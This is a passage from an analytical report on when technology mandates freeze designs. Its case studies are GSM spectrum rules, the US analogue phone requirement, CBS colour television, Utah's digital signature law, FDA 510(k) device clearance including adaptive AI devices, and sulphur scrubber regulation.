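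For those four years the reservation meets all three conditions for a frozen design. It excluded UMTS, which was a viable alternative for the band, and the reason for exclusivity had gone. The harm was limited, because UMTS operated elsewhere and many Europeans still had GSM phones that needed the band. Opening the band also created a problem of fairness between operators with 900 MHz licences and competitors without them, which the new directive required governments to examine. The amended text named GSM and UMTS and also allowed any other system that could coexist with GSM. The Commission could set the technical conditions by itself, so the next technology would not need another directive.

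### What Europe gained and gave up

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, took the opposite approach to digital phones. From 1994 it sold licences and let carriers choose which standard to use, and they deployed four. Gandal and colleagues found that by 2003 three of these, including GSM and CDMA, had nearly equivalent nationwide coverage, although no regulator had required it.

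Where carriers could choose their own technology, some adopted CDMA while Europe was closed to it. ETSI later selected Wideband CDMA, a variant of the American method, as the radio technique for UMTS, Europe's 3G system. The other main 3G standard, CDMA2000, was a direct upgrade of existing CDMA networks. Europe thus avoided part of the usual disadvantage of choosing early, because carriers elsewhere had kept the better radio method in use until Europe could adopt it. If every country had reserved its spectrum for GSM, CDMA might not have been tried commercially.

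The European process also favoured European companies. Gandal and colleagues explain that ETSI weighted members' votes by their turnover in Europe and needed 71 percent to approve a standard. Qualcomm, the American company behind CDMA, had no significant European revenue. The New York Times reported that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and three other senior American officials wrote to the Europeans to express concern about their 3G policy. The Europeans agreed not to bar other recognised standards. But Cabral and Salant (2009) note in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* that national regulators allocated frequencies in a way that made CDMA2000 difficult to deploy, and no operator used it in Europe's 3G bands.

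In early 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and Wideband CDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that tying operators to Wideband CDMA might prove very costly. The figures overstated CDMA2000's advantage because carriers could install it as a fairly simple upgrade, and Wideband CDMA later became the more widely used of the two.

Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, tried to measure whether a single standard helped mobile phones spread, using data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that the share of people with mobile phones follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point and then slowly again. They then estimated what made the curve steeper. Of the 118 countries with analogue networks, 105 had one system and 13 had competing systems. In their more detailed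 estimates, competing analogue systems slowed growth by about 6 to 7 percent a year.

That result depends on the model's assumptions. The effect disappeared in a version that allowed countries to keep part of their initial differences. For digital networks, the estimates also pointed towards slower growth with competing systems, but only eight countries had competing systems, and the margin of error was too wide to support a conclusion. Competition between operators had a clearer effect on digital growth than the choice of standard did. Gruber and Verboven thought that the American approach might have slowed the spread of existing phones while giving CDMA a chance to develop.

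Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied only digital networks, using data on 32 industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000. Their main estimates cover 25 countries. Countries that mandated one standard launched digital service sooner, and phones spread faster there, but prices were higher. They suggest that companies with incompatible systems compete harder for each customer, because a customer who has bought a rival system's phone is expensive to win back.

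These estimates are also fragile. The effect on the spread of phones became statistically significant only after the researchers corrected for countries launching digital service at different times. The price estimate is so large that, read literally, a single standard would have multiplied prices many thousands of times, so at most its direction is informative. Customers in the United States, Canada and Mexico also paid to receive calls, which appears to have discouraged people from buying phones and makes it harder to blame the mix of standards for slower adoption there. Nokia, a leading maker of GSM equipment, helped to fund the research. Together, the two studies suggest that a single standard probably helped phones to spread but did not make them cheaper.

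Neither study could measure how a single standard affects invention. Cabral and Salant studied this question with a mathematical model of two companies that spend money on improving their technology. If both use one standard, an improvement by either benefits both. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of making the improvement, a company gains from its own success only 70 percent of the time, because in the other cases it would have had the improvement anyway. Each company therefore has an incentive to rely on the other's work.

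Two companies have more reason to invest when they use separate standards. A company that succeeds alone can bargain from strength when the two later agree on a common standard, and a company that matches its rival's success avoids bargaining from weakness. Cabral and Salant show that if the immediate profit from standardising is small, the companies will choose to wait, and that waiting can be better for consumers too. In their model the companies standardise once one of them has made the breakthrough, so the argument is more about when to standardise than whether to.

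The model assumes that both companies own whatever either adds to a shared standard. In practice an inventor can patent an improvement and charge for it, as Qualcomm did with CDMA, so companies are less tempted to wait for others. The history still fits the model reasonably well, since the major change in radio method came from a company outside the European process.

### The analogue phone rule

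The FCC later left the choice to carriers, but when it created the American cellular service in the early 1980s, it required every carrier to use one analogue system, the Advanced Mobile Phone Service (AMPS). According to a 2002 FCC notice in the Federal Register, it wanted customers to be able to use the same phone in other parts of the country, and to switch between the two carriers in each local market without buying another phone. The second reason mattered because phones were expensive. Gruber and Verboven cite a price of about $3,000 at the beginning of the 1980s.

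AMPS was the best available product and gave the whole country one network, so at first the rule achieved what the FCC wanted. From 1995 carriers could convert their frequencies to digital service, but they still had to keep enough analogue equipment running to serve any customer with an AMPS phone. They therefore had to pay for two networks and set aside spectrum that digital phones would have used more efficiently. Newer competitors that had bought digital licences had no such duty.

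By 2002 the original reasons for the rule had mostly gone. Phones were cheap, and carriers often subsidised them. The FCC found that 94 percent of Americans lived in counties with at least three mobile operators. NTIA (2002), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, told the FCC that the rule "squanders spectrum capacity, constrains innovation, and creates marketplace inequities". It added in a footnote that shoppers could hardly find an analogue-only phone for sale.

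The FCC also pointed out that the newer carriers had built nationwide service without a mandated standard. However, American carriers could compete with incompatible digital systems partly because the FCC's rule had given them a common analogue system. Some of the newer carriers' phones could switch to the old analogue network in places without a compatible digital one.

Some people still needed analogue service. Digital phones emit pulses that can cause a buzz in hearing aids, and about two and a half million cars had emergency-call systems that used the analogue network. NTIA therefore recommended a five-year transition, and the FCC adopted one that ended on February 18, 2008. During that time it required certain carriers to report whether people with hearing aids could get digital phones that worked for them. The alarm industry later asked for more time. According to TV Tech's *Analog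 Cell Phone Sunset Date Affirmed*, the FCC refused because it found that companies had enough time and equipment to replace their analogue alarm radios.

The notice period did not protect everyone. Svensson reported in *Old cell phone network going off air disconnecting OnStar cars* that about 500,000 cars with OnStar, an emergency and navigation service, depended on the analogue network. One owner had chosen a Saab for her teenage son in 2003 because it had OnStar. The FCC had already decided to let the network close, but nobody had told her.

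The analogue rule froze a design, at least in the last few years before 2002. It allowed digital phones but penalised carriers that wanted to use only digital. By then, digital service was better for almost everyone, and neither competition nor roaming still depended on AMPS. The following five years are harder to criticise, since they gave a smaller group of users time to switch. Congress deserves some credit for the repeal. In 1996 it ordered the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and remove those that competition had made unnecessary, and the FCC dropped the analogue requirement in one of these reviews.

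### An incompatible colour television

The FCC made a much worse choice with colour television, though it cost less to undo. In October 1950 it approved a system from the broadcaster CBS as the only legal standard for commercial colour broadcasts. Spinning discs of coloured filters in the camera and receiver produced red, blue and green pictures in such quick succession that the eye merged them. The colour was good, but the signal used different numbers of lines per picture and pictures per second from ordinary television, so the millions of black-and-white sets Americans already owned could not show CBS colour programmes, even in black and white, without an adapter.

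The FCC knew about this problem, which was one reason it hurried. Every month Americans bought more sets that could not receive the CBS signal, so a delay would make the system harder to introduce, a clear case of the Collingridge dilemma. The FCC first offered to postpone its decision if manufacturers would build new sets that could handle both signals, but too few agreed.

RCA, which was developing a rival system that existing sets could receive, sued. In *RCA v. United States* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision, although Justice Frankfurter questioned the need for haste when the technology was moving so quickly. CBS began commercial colour broadcasts in June 1951, when almost no viewers had sets that could show them. In October the government asked CBS to stop making colour sets to save materials during the Korean War, and the broadcasts ended too.

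Meanwhile, an industry committee developed a compatible system. It sent a normal black-and-white picture, which old sets could display, and added the colour information in a part of the signal that those sets ignored. CBS gave up its system in 1953, and that December the FCC approved the compatible one.

The CBS rule clearly excluded alternatives, but in 1950 it probably did not exclude a viable one, because RCA's colour pictures were still poor in the FCC's tests. By 1953 a better system existed, and the FCC adopted it within months of receiving the industry's proposal, so the third condition fails. The reversal was easy because consumers had bought almost no CBS sets, and the war may have helped by stopping production before they bought more. Full-power American stations broadcast in the 1953 format until they switched to digital in June 2009, and for most of that time the strongest reason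 to keep it was the large number of sets in people's homes.

### Utah's digital signatures

In 1995 Utah passed the world's first law setting up a full legal system for digital signatures. It relied on public-key cryptography, in which each user has a private key and a matching public key. The user signs a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. The check proves that the two keys match but not who owns them, so the law provided for state-licensed companies, called certification authorities, to check people's identities and issue certificates linking each person to a public key.

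When a signature was backed by such a certificate, courts had to presume that the person named in the certificate had signed the document. The authority could limit its liability by stating in the certificate how much others should rely on it. The customer had to take reasonable care of the private key. Washington and Minnesota soon passed similar laws.

The lawyer Bradford Biddle attacked this arrangement in two articles, *Misplaced Priorities* (1996) and *Legislating Market Winners* (1997). He objected to how the law divided losses. Someone who lost control of a private key might be bound by a forged contract, while federal law limited a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. He also thought legislators were endorsing a business model before anyone had shown that customers wanted it. A service that could attract customers only when the law shifted its costs onto them was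 probably not worth having.

Jane Winn, a law professor, reached a similar view in *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001), with several years' experience to draw on. Utah had expected strangers to meet online and need a trusted third party to identify them. But most businesses that traded electronically already had contracts with each other, and shoppers used credit cards, whose issuers absorbed much of the risk, so neither group had much use for a personal certificate.

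Few companies took out licences under Utah's 1995 digital signature act, and few people bought certificates. In 2000 Utah adopted a separate law on electronic transactions that did not favour any technology. That year Congress also passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), under which a court may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic. States could replace E-SIGN's rules with their own only if they adopted the standard model law or if their rules did not require a specific technology or give one greater legal status. Utah repealed its 1995 act in 2006.

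The Utah law meets the first condition only weakly, since it gave certificates better legal treatment but left other kinds of signature valid. Viable alternatives existed, including typed names and clicks on an "I agree" button. The law stayed on the books for about a decade after its critics had identified the problem, so it formally outlasted its reason. But it froze nothing, because almost nobody used the certificates. The main loss was the effort that officials and a few companies put into it.

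The cryptography in Utah's scheme was sound, but legislators applied it to the wrong service. They used it to identify individual signers, whereas web browsers came to rely on public-key certificates to identify websites.

### A purchasing rule that agencies worked around

The American government also tried to choose the protocols that computers use to communicate. In the 1980s most governments and large computer companies expected Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols from the international standards bodies, to become the standard. From August 1990 federal agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new networking products. The government wanted computers from different manufacturers to work together, so that it wouldn't depend on one.

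The rival TCP/IP protocols, which now run the internet, were already in use. The American military had adopted them on its research network in 1983, and universities received them as part of a popular version of the Unix operating system. OSI products were late and expensive, and had few other users to connect with. Agencies could get waivers. They could also buy equipment that supported OSI and run TCP/IP on it, because the rule covered only purchases. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement and let agencies choose.

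The rule therefore excluded very little. It fails the first condition in practice because agencies could use TCP/IP, a viable alternative that served the government's purpose better, without waiting for an amendment. A strict version, with no waivers and a requirement that agencies use what they bought, could have done real damage for several years. It might also have given OSI the users it lacked, roughly as the GSM directive did for GSM, although OSI would have had to displace an established network and GSM did not.

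### Why GSM worked and Utah's law did not

Engineers had worked on a European mobile standard for five years before the Council reserved the band, and they kept control of the details afterwards. Utah's legislators also built on existing science, since public-key cryptography was almost twenty years old, but they lacked experience with the licensed authorities the system depended on. They had no evidence of what a certificate would cost, who would pay for it or who would bear the loss if a key was misplaced or stolen, yet they wrote answers to all of these questions into the statute. The 1987 directive left most such questions open.

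The GSM operators also committed in writing within three months of the directive. The law made it safer to do what they already wanted, so it is hard to say how much of GSM's success came from the mandate. Operators might have deployed it without exclusive rights to the band, though probably later and in fewer countries at first. No comparable group of banks or retailers promised to accept Utah's certificates. Television manufacturers had openly refused to support the CBS system, which should have warned the FCC.

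Finally, GSM customers gained directly when other countries adopted the same system, because their phones worked there and manufacturers could sell one product across the continent. Gandal and colleagues rightly caution that this gain is limited. A caller on one network can reach a subscriber on any other if the two are connected, so compatibility matters mostly for travel and the cost of equipment. Wider use of Utah certificates offered much less benefit, since a person signing a contract needed only the other party to accept the signature. OSI promised a large gain from common use, but TCP/IP already provided it.

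A successful mandate is harder to change later because more people depend on the technology. The FCC could abandon the CBS system and Utah could repeal its act with little disruption because few people depended on either. When newer systems needed GSM's frequencies, Europe had to protect the GSM phones already in use across the continent. The FCC had to give drivers and people with hearing aids five years to leave the analogue network.

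## How do medical-device rules tie new products to old ones?

American medical-device law favours no particular technology, but for most devices that need review, it requires the maker to show that the new product is much like one already on sale. As a result, hip implants descended from abandoned designs have reached patients, and makers of devices with no close relative have faced a longer and more expensive review. The law has rarely frozen a design, because makers can change a device a little at a time. It came closest to doing so with software, when regulators approved one fixed version of programs that could have kept learning.

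### The 510(k) route

Before 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could review a device before sale only by classifying it as a drug, as it did with contact lenses. Pressure for a device law grew after the failure of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that reports had linked to at least 16 deaths by 1975. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA commissioned, the law required the agency to sort every type of device into three classes.

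Class I covers products such as toothbrushes, for which general rules on manufacturing and on reporting injuries are enough. Class II covers products such as infusion pumps, which need more than the general rules but are understood well enough for officials to write a performance standard. Class III covers devices that sustain life or may carry an unreasonable risk, when nobody yet knows enough to write such a standard. A Class III device needs premarket approval, so its maker must give FDA evidence, normally including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective.

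Most other new devices that need review take a lighter route, named after section 510(k) of the statute:

1. The maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device.
2. It names a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it.
3. FDA compares the two. If their technology differs, FDA may ask for data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.
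4. If FDA agrees, the maker may sell the device under the rules that apply to the predicate. If not, the device falls automatically into Class III, and the maker must seek premarket approval or persuade FDA to move it to a lower class.

FDA classified the types of device on sale in 1976 but did not examine the individual products. Many comparisons between new and old devices therefore start from a device that no official ever judged safe. The Institute of Medicine adds that doctors' continued use of the surviving Class II products gives at least some confidence in them.

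Congress did not define substantial equivalence, and FDA interpreted it generously. The agency was short of staff, and each refusal would have led to a full approval or a reclassification, both of which took far more work. From 1976 to 2009 it refused only 1 to 4 percent of notifications a year. It also began to accept chains of predicates, in which a new device matched an earlier one, which had matched one before it, and so on back to 1976.

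In 1990 Congress endorsed this approach and dropped the need to trace a chain back. Makers could then compare a new device with a recent, better product, which made gradual improvement easier, but they did not have to choose a recent one. A device could serve as a predicate unless FDA or a court had ordered it off the market, so a product still qualified even if its own maker had withdrawn it because it failed too often.

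### The ancestry of a hip implant

DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. Congress meant Class III devices, including hips of this kind, to go through premarket approval. But the 1976 law let existing Class III types, and new devices equivalent to them, use the 510(k) route until FDA issued a regulation requiring premarket approval for that type. FDA had not issued one for these hips, and in July 2008 it cleared the ASR XL without a clinical study.

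*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA files to trace the implant's predicates through 95 devices, including 52 different cups, over more than five decades. The chain ended in three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had used before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

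DePuy matched the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball to earlier devices separately, although no earlier device had combined the three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The comparison could show that each feature had a precedent, but not how the features would work together.

The Australian joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery with DePuy's hip implant in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

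Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have exposed the problem, since Australian registry data showed it after nine months. That is plausible, but the registry had far more patients than most device trials, and a small trial might have missed it.

Surgical meshes have long chains too. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. It found that most makers cited a single predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors, spread on average over seven generations, and one had 165. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that researchers use the term "predicate creep" for the buildup of small differences in material, power source or part of the body along such a chain. This is nearly the opposite of a frozen design. The sealed-beam headlamp stayed the same after better lamps existed,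 whereas hip implants kept changing and none of the changes got a full examination.

Amending the rules still took a very long time. In 1990 Congress directed FDA to set a schedule for requiring premarket approval of the remaining Class III devices. For metal-on-metal hips, FDA proposed the requirement in January 2013 and issued the final order in February 2016, according to its *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The final order came more than 25 years after Congress's instruction and over five years after the worldwide recall.

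### The 2011 verdict and the recall figures

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was similarity to an earlier device. It recommended that Congress replace the process with a new system that would follow devices throughout their life. But it thought nobody yet had the information needed to design one, and asked FDA to gather it first.

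The committee saw no public-health crisis and said it was not suggesting that "all, many, or even any" of the devices on sale were unsafe. It also could not tell whether the process helped or hindered innovation, because the data did not exist. Industry studies had measured how quickly devices reached the market, but the committee did not accept speed as a stand-in for better health care.

Researchers have since used recalls as a rough guide to safety. A review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, describes a count by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009. FDA had cleared 80 of the recalled devices through 510(k), including 13 Class III devices that had used this lighter route. Because 510(k) handles nearly all devices, it will also produce most of the recalls. From 2003 to 2007, FDA evaluated more than 13,000 510(k) notifications and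 only 217 original applications for premarket approval.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Although 97 percent of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk recall. Premarket approval covers the products whose failure does the most harm, and clinical trials presumably do not make devices worse, so the difference reflects the kinds of device more than the quality of the reviews.

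The risk of recall for an ordinary 510(k) device appears modest. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 197 of 3,194 plastic-surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 were recalled, and only 11 of those recalls were in the most serious category.

These figures compare routes and types of product. They don't show whether a flawed predicate makes the devices based on it more dangerous. Answering that would require comparing devices based on recalled predicates with devices based on sound ones. The mechanism is clear enough, though. Because FDA must accept any legally marketed device as a predicate, the Institute of Medicine warned that flawed decisions "become embedded" and that FDA must repeat them.

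### The standards FDA never wrote

Comparison with a predicate was supposed to be only part of the control over Class II devices. The 1976 law also called for performance standards for them. Despite the name, these standards could cover a device's construction and ingredients as well as its results, so some would effectively have been design standards.

FDA wrote almost no performance standards for Class II devices. *FDA Regulatory Programs*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, counted one standard, for infant apnea monitors, and about 1,100 Class II devices. That count comes from a single source, but the Institute of Medicine also describes a failure to establish the standards and blames it partly on a lack of money. Without the standards, a Class II device had to meet the same entry test as a Class I device.

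In 1990 Congress stopped requiring a performance standard for every Class II device. The law now requires one only if the government decides that it is necessary. Congress also allowed FDA to impose other requirements, known as special controls, at its discretion, and simplified the procedure for writing performance standards.

Officials wrote device standards too slowly, so new products were compared with an existing product, the predicate, instead. The usual complaint about early technical rules is that officials write them too soon and in too much detail. An existing product is a crude benchmark because its weaknesses become part of the benchmark, whereas a standard for infusion pumps could have specified how accurately a pump must deliver a drug. But an agency that could not write 1,100 standards could hardly have kept them up to date, and outdated standards for a thousand devices might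 well have frozen more designs than the predicate rule did.

### Who pays for being first

A device with no suitable predicate faces a much harder route to market. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, respondents estimated that they spent an average of $24 million on FDA requirements to bring a device through 510(k) and $75 million through premarket approval, though companies have an interest in reporting high figures. Since 1997, the maker of a novel device with low or moderate risk has been able to ask FDA to place it directly in Class I or II, which reduces this burden.

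Even among devices that need premarket approval, the first of a kind takes longer to review. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device approved in each new product category with those that followed it. An earlier version of the study describes data on approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first device spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer under review than the next entrant. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, possibly because they can least afford the delay.

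Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell when FDA published objective guidelines on what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. For nine types of device, approval times for later entrants dropped by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after such guidance appeared, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

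Nine cases is a small sample, and FDA may have issued guidance when its reviewers were already comfortable with a device. But the result suggests that uncertainty about the test delayed pioneers more than its strictness did, since a company can plan for a demanding requirement that it can read in advance. This counts against the view that regulators should always wait to write requirements for a new technology.

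### What happened when FDA loosened the rules

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) measured the effects of device rules by studying types of device that FDA had moved to a less regulated class. FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, so their makers could use 510(k) instead of premarket approval. It moved another 56 from Class II to Class I, which generally freed them from review before sale.

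Rogers compared changes in these types with changes over the same period in similar types that did not move. If both groups were following the same trend beforehand, a later gap between them is probably due to the change of class. Rogers used three comparison groups: types with similar records before the move, types that treat similar conditions, and types that FDA reclassified only later. The groups showed no sign of diverging before the moves, which supports the method.

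For the 12 device types that left Class III, patents and new device submissions rose by at least 140 percent, and by more than 300 percent in some comparisons. The later patents received two to three times as many citations. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600 percent, but from a base of about one new company per device type every ten years. The quarter of companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced quarter.

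Safety did not clearly change for this group. Serious injury reports rose, but the rise could be due to chance, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggested an increase in hospitalisations large enough to matter. With only 12 device types, the study could easily have missed a real harm.

The effect on innovation was smaller for the 56 device types that moved to Class I. Patenting rose by 62 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Prices for medical procedures that used these devices fell by 32 percent, an estimate based on the 15 types that a language model could match to insurance claims. When human coders did the matching, the fall was less than half as large.

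Safety improved in this group, with reported hospitalisations falling by 61 to 71 percent relative to the comparison types. Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. While FDA reviewed a device, its maker could often defend itself in court by showing it had complied with FDA's requirements. Once the device moved to Class I, the maker lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies, which have assets to lose, improved more than small ones. When FDA deregulated another batch of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not change.

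FDA had chosen these 56 types because they already had low rates of serious injury, so the result does not extend to hip implants. It does suggest that for old, well-understood products, review before sale no longer added much protection but still kept competitors out. Some of those restrictions also lasted longer than necessary. Moving daily-wear soft contact lenses out of Class III took nearly a decade, largely because FDA relied on confidential data from manufacturers.

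Rogers tried to estimate when it becomes safe to loosen regulation of a device type. The fitted lines put the break-even point at about 30 years after the type's introduction for a move from Class III to II, and about 63 years for a move from II to I. These estimates are rough because they rest on few cases, and age is a poor measure when the design keeps changing. Metal-on-metal hips had been in use for more than 30 years when FDA cleared the ASR XL, but its particular combination of parts was new.

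### Software that changes after approval

FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker that changes a device significantly generally has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. A hip implant stays the same after surgery, but a program that learns from data could improve every month or get worse.

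For a learning system, that could mean a new filing each time the maker retrained it. Makers therefore sell locked versions, which do not learn from patients after authorisation. The filing rules made a device that kept learning impractical, though the law did not forbid one. There was also good reason for caution, because an algorithm that goes on learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out. But locking carries a safety risk too, because hospitals' scanners and patients change, and a frozen program can become less accurate without anyone noticing. According to *AEGIS*, FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions cannot capture this gradual decline.

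In 2019, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker include future changes in its original application and have FDA approve them along with the device. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, and FDA issued guidance for AI software in December 2024 and again in August 2025.

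The developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, for example, updated it under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and confirm that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. In effect, FDA had approved a test that later versions must pass instead of approving a single version.

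The plans do not allow a device to learn without supervision or serve a new medical purpose, and they do not allow any model the maker likes to be swapped in. The maker also has to foresee its changes, which is easier for retraining on more scans than for adopting a kind of model that nobody has invented yet.

Few companies have used change control plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43, or 5.4 percent, had one. The researchers found that companies with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, and concluded that some unidentified barrier remained. Perhaps many makers are content with a fixed version and an occasional new 510(k). If so, the old rule held them back less than its critics supposed. But the low figure may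 also reflect timing, since the period includes nearly two years before FDA issued its final guidance.

AI entered medicine despite the fixed-version rule. By June 2026 FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most through 510(k) and many for reading medical images. Other software, including some programs that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice, never needed FDA's permission. But FDA does not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Such a system can give answers its maker never listed, so it is hard to compare with a predicate or cover with a plan written in advance.

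It is too early to call the locked algorithm a frozen design. The rule did penalise devices that keep learning, but nobody has yet shown that such devices would be as safe without review as locked ones, and drift remains a concern. European lawmakers reached a similar compromise in the AI Act. A system that changes substantially must be assessed again, unless the maker defined the change at the first assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

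## When does a mandate freeze a design, and when does it improve one?

Comparing the rules for car exhausts, telephones and medical devices cannot show which feature of a rule mattered, because the cases differ in so many ways. Sulphur pollution from American power plants is closer to an experiment, because one industry controlled one pollutant first under a rigid rule and then under a flexible one. This history suggests that even a rigid rule stimulates invention, though mostly of ways to make the required device cheaper. Research across many companies and countries is broadly consistent with this, but it rarely distinguishes rules that name a device from rules that set a result.

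### Sulphur scrubbers under two kinds of rule

A scrubber passes a power plant's exhaust gas through a chemical, usually wet limestone, that absorbs sulphur dioxide. London power stations had scrubbers from 1926, but American plants had almost none until about 1970. In 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to emitting 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in their fuel. Operators could meet the limit by burning naturally low-sulphur coal, cleaning sulphur out of the coal first, or using a scrubber.

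Congress narrowed that choice in 1977. Under the resulting EPA rule, most new plants had to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, or 70 percent if they emitted very little. Cleaning the coal removed less than 30 percent, so in practice a new plant needed a scrubber. Although the rule was written as a performance standard, it worked much like a design standard. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001), it was meant to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal.

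In 1990 Congress repealed the 90 percent requirement and set up a market in permits. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted. A plant that removed more sulphur than it had to could now sell its spare permits.

Popp studied 180 scrubbers to see whether this changed what engineers invented. Of the 41 installed under the 90 percent rule, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent removed more. Of the 26 installed in the 1990s under the new law, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

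Popp then estimated how much patents had contributed. He counted sulphur-control patents from 1900 onwards and gave each a weight that rises as the idea spreads and falls as it becomes obsolete. For a patent granted s years ago, the weight is

e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))

The weight given to each patent peaks at about 0.48 after four years. Popp added up the weighted patents to get a stock of knowledge for each year, then compared it with the performance of the scrubbers that plants installed that year, allowing for coal prices and other rules. A patent from before 1990 raised sulfur dioxide removal by only 0.0003 percentage points at its peak. A patent from the 1990s raised it by 0.024 points, so a typical year's 66 patents added about 1.6 points.

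The earlier patents still made scrubbers cheaper to run. Four years after it was granted, the average pre-1990 patent had cut a scrubber's yearly running cost by about $4,000, from an average of $3.05 million. Operators had to buy a scrubber but gained nothing by removing more than 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, so inventors worked on lowering costs.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) judge the old rules much more favorably in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*. Before 1970 inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year, although the government had paid for research since the 1950s. After Congress required national air standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. The capital cost of a standard scrubber halved over about twenty years. Operators also learned from experience, and each time American plants doubled the total electricity they had generated with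 wet limestone scrubbers, the cost of running the scrubbers fell to 83 percent of its earlier level.

They also found that changes in the law explained 64 percent of the variation in one set of patent counts and 39 percent in a broader set, while government research spending explained 4 percent in the broader set. The figures for law probably overstate its influence, because the researchers decided when inventors were likely to be responding to each law. But the jump after 1970 is too large for that choice to explain.

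Inventors also responded to laws that never passed. Patents peaked in 1988, after the Senate had tried and failed to tighten the Clean Air Act. Ashford and colleagues write that chemical companies similarly began looking for substitutes for toxic industrial chemicals called polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) years before the government regulated them. They add that some uncertainty about future rules helps, because too much certainty encourages companies to do the minimum. The cluster of scrubbers at exactly 90 percent is consistent with this.

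Popp disagrees with Taylor and colleagues about what permit trading achieved. The best scrubbers already removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide by 1989, which suggests that the technology existed and the 1990 law gave operators a reason to buy it. Popp tested this by letting older patents take 17 years to reach full effect, and still found that they barely improved removal. That test is not decisive, because his measure of 1990s knowledge starts near zero in 1990 and grows through the decade, so it would also reflect anything else that improved over those years.

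The plants buying scrubbers had changed as well. Once the law allowed a choice, plants made 55 percent of the 1995 reductions by switching fuel, mainly to low-sulphur coal. Companies typically switched fuel at many plants and put a few very effective scrubbers on the others, which raised the average removal rate. The evidence is therefore good for Popp's point about incentives, but weaker for the claim that the 1990s inventions themselves raised removal.

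The 90 percent rule did discourage research on cleaning coal before burning it. Patents for coal cleaning grew quickly in the early 1970s, fell steeply after 1979 and did not recover when Congress repealed the rule. The technology might never have become good enough, but the rule removed much of the incentive to develop it. The flexible law also hurt inventors who had worked on cheaper dry scrubbers in the 1980s because they expected Congress to require them at existing plants. Permit trading made low-sulphur coal the better bargain, and the expected market disappeared.

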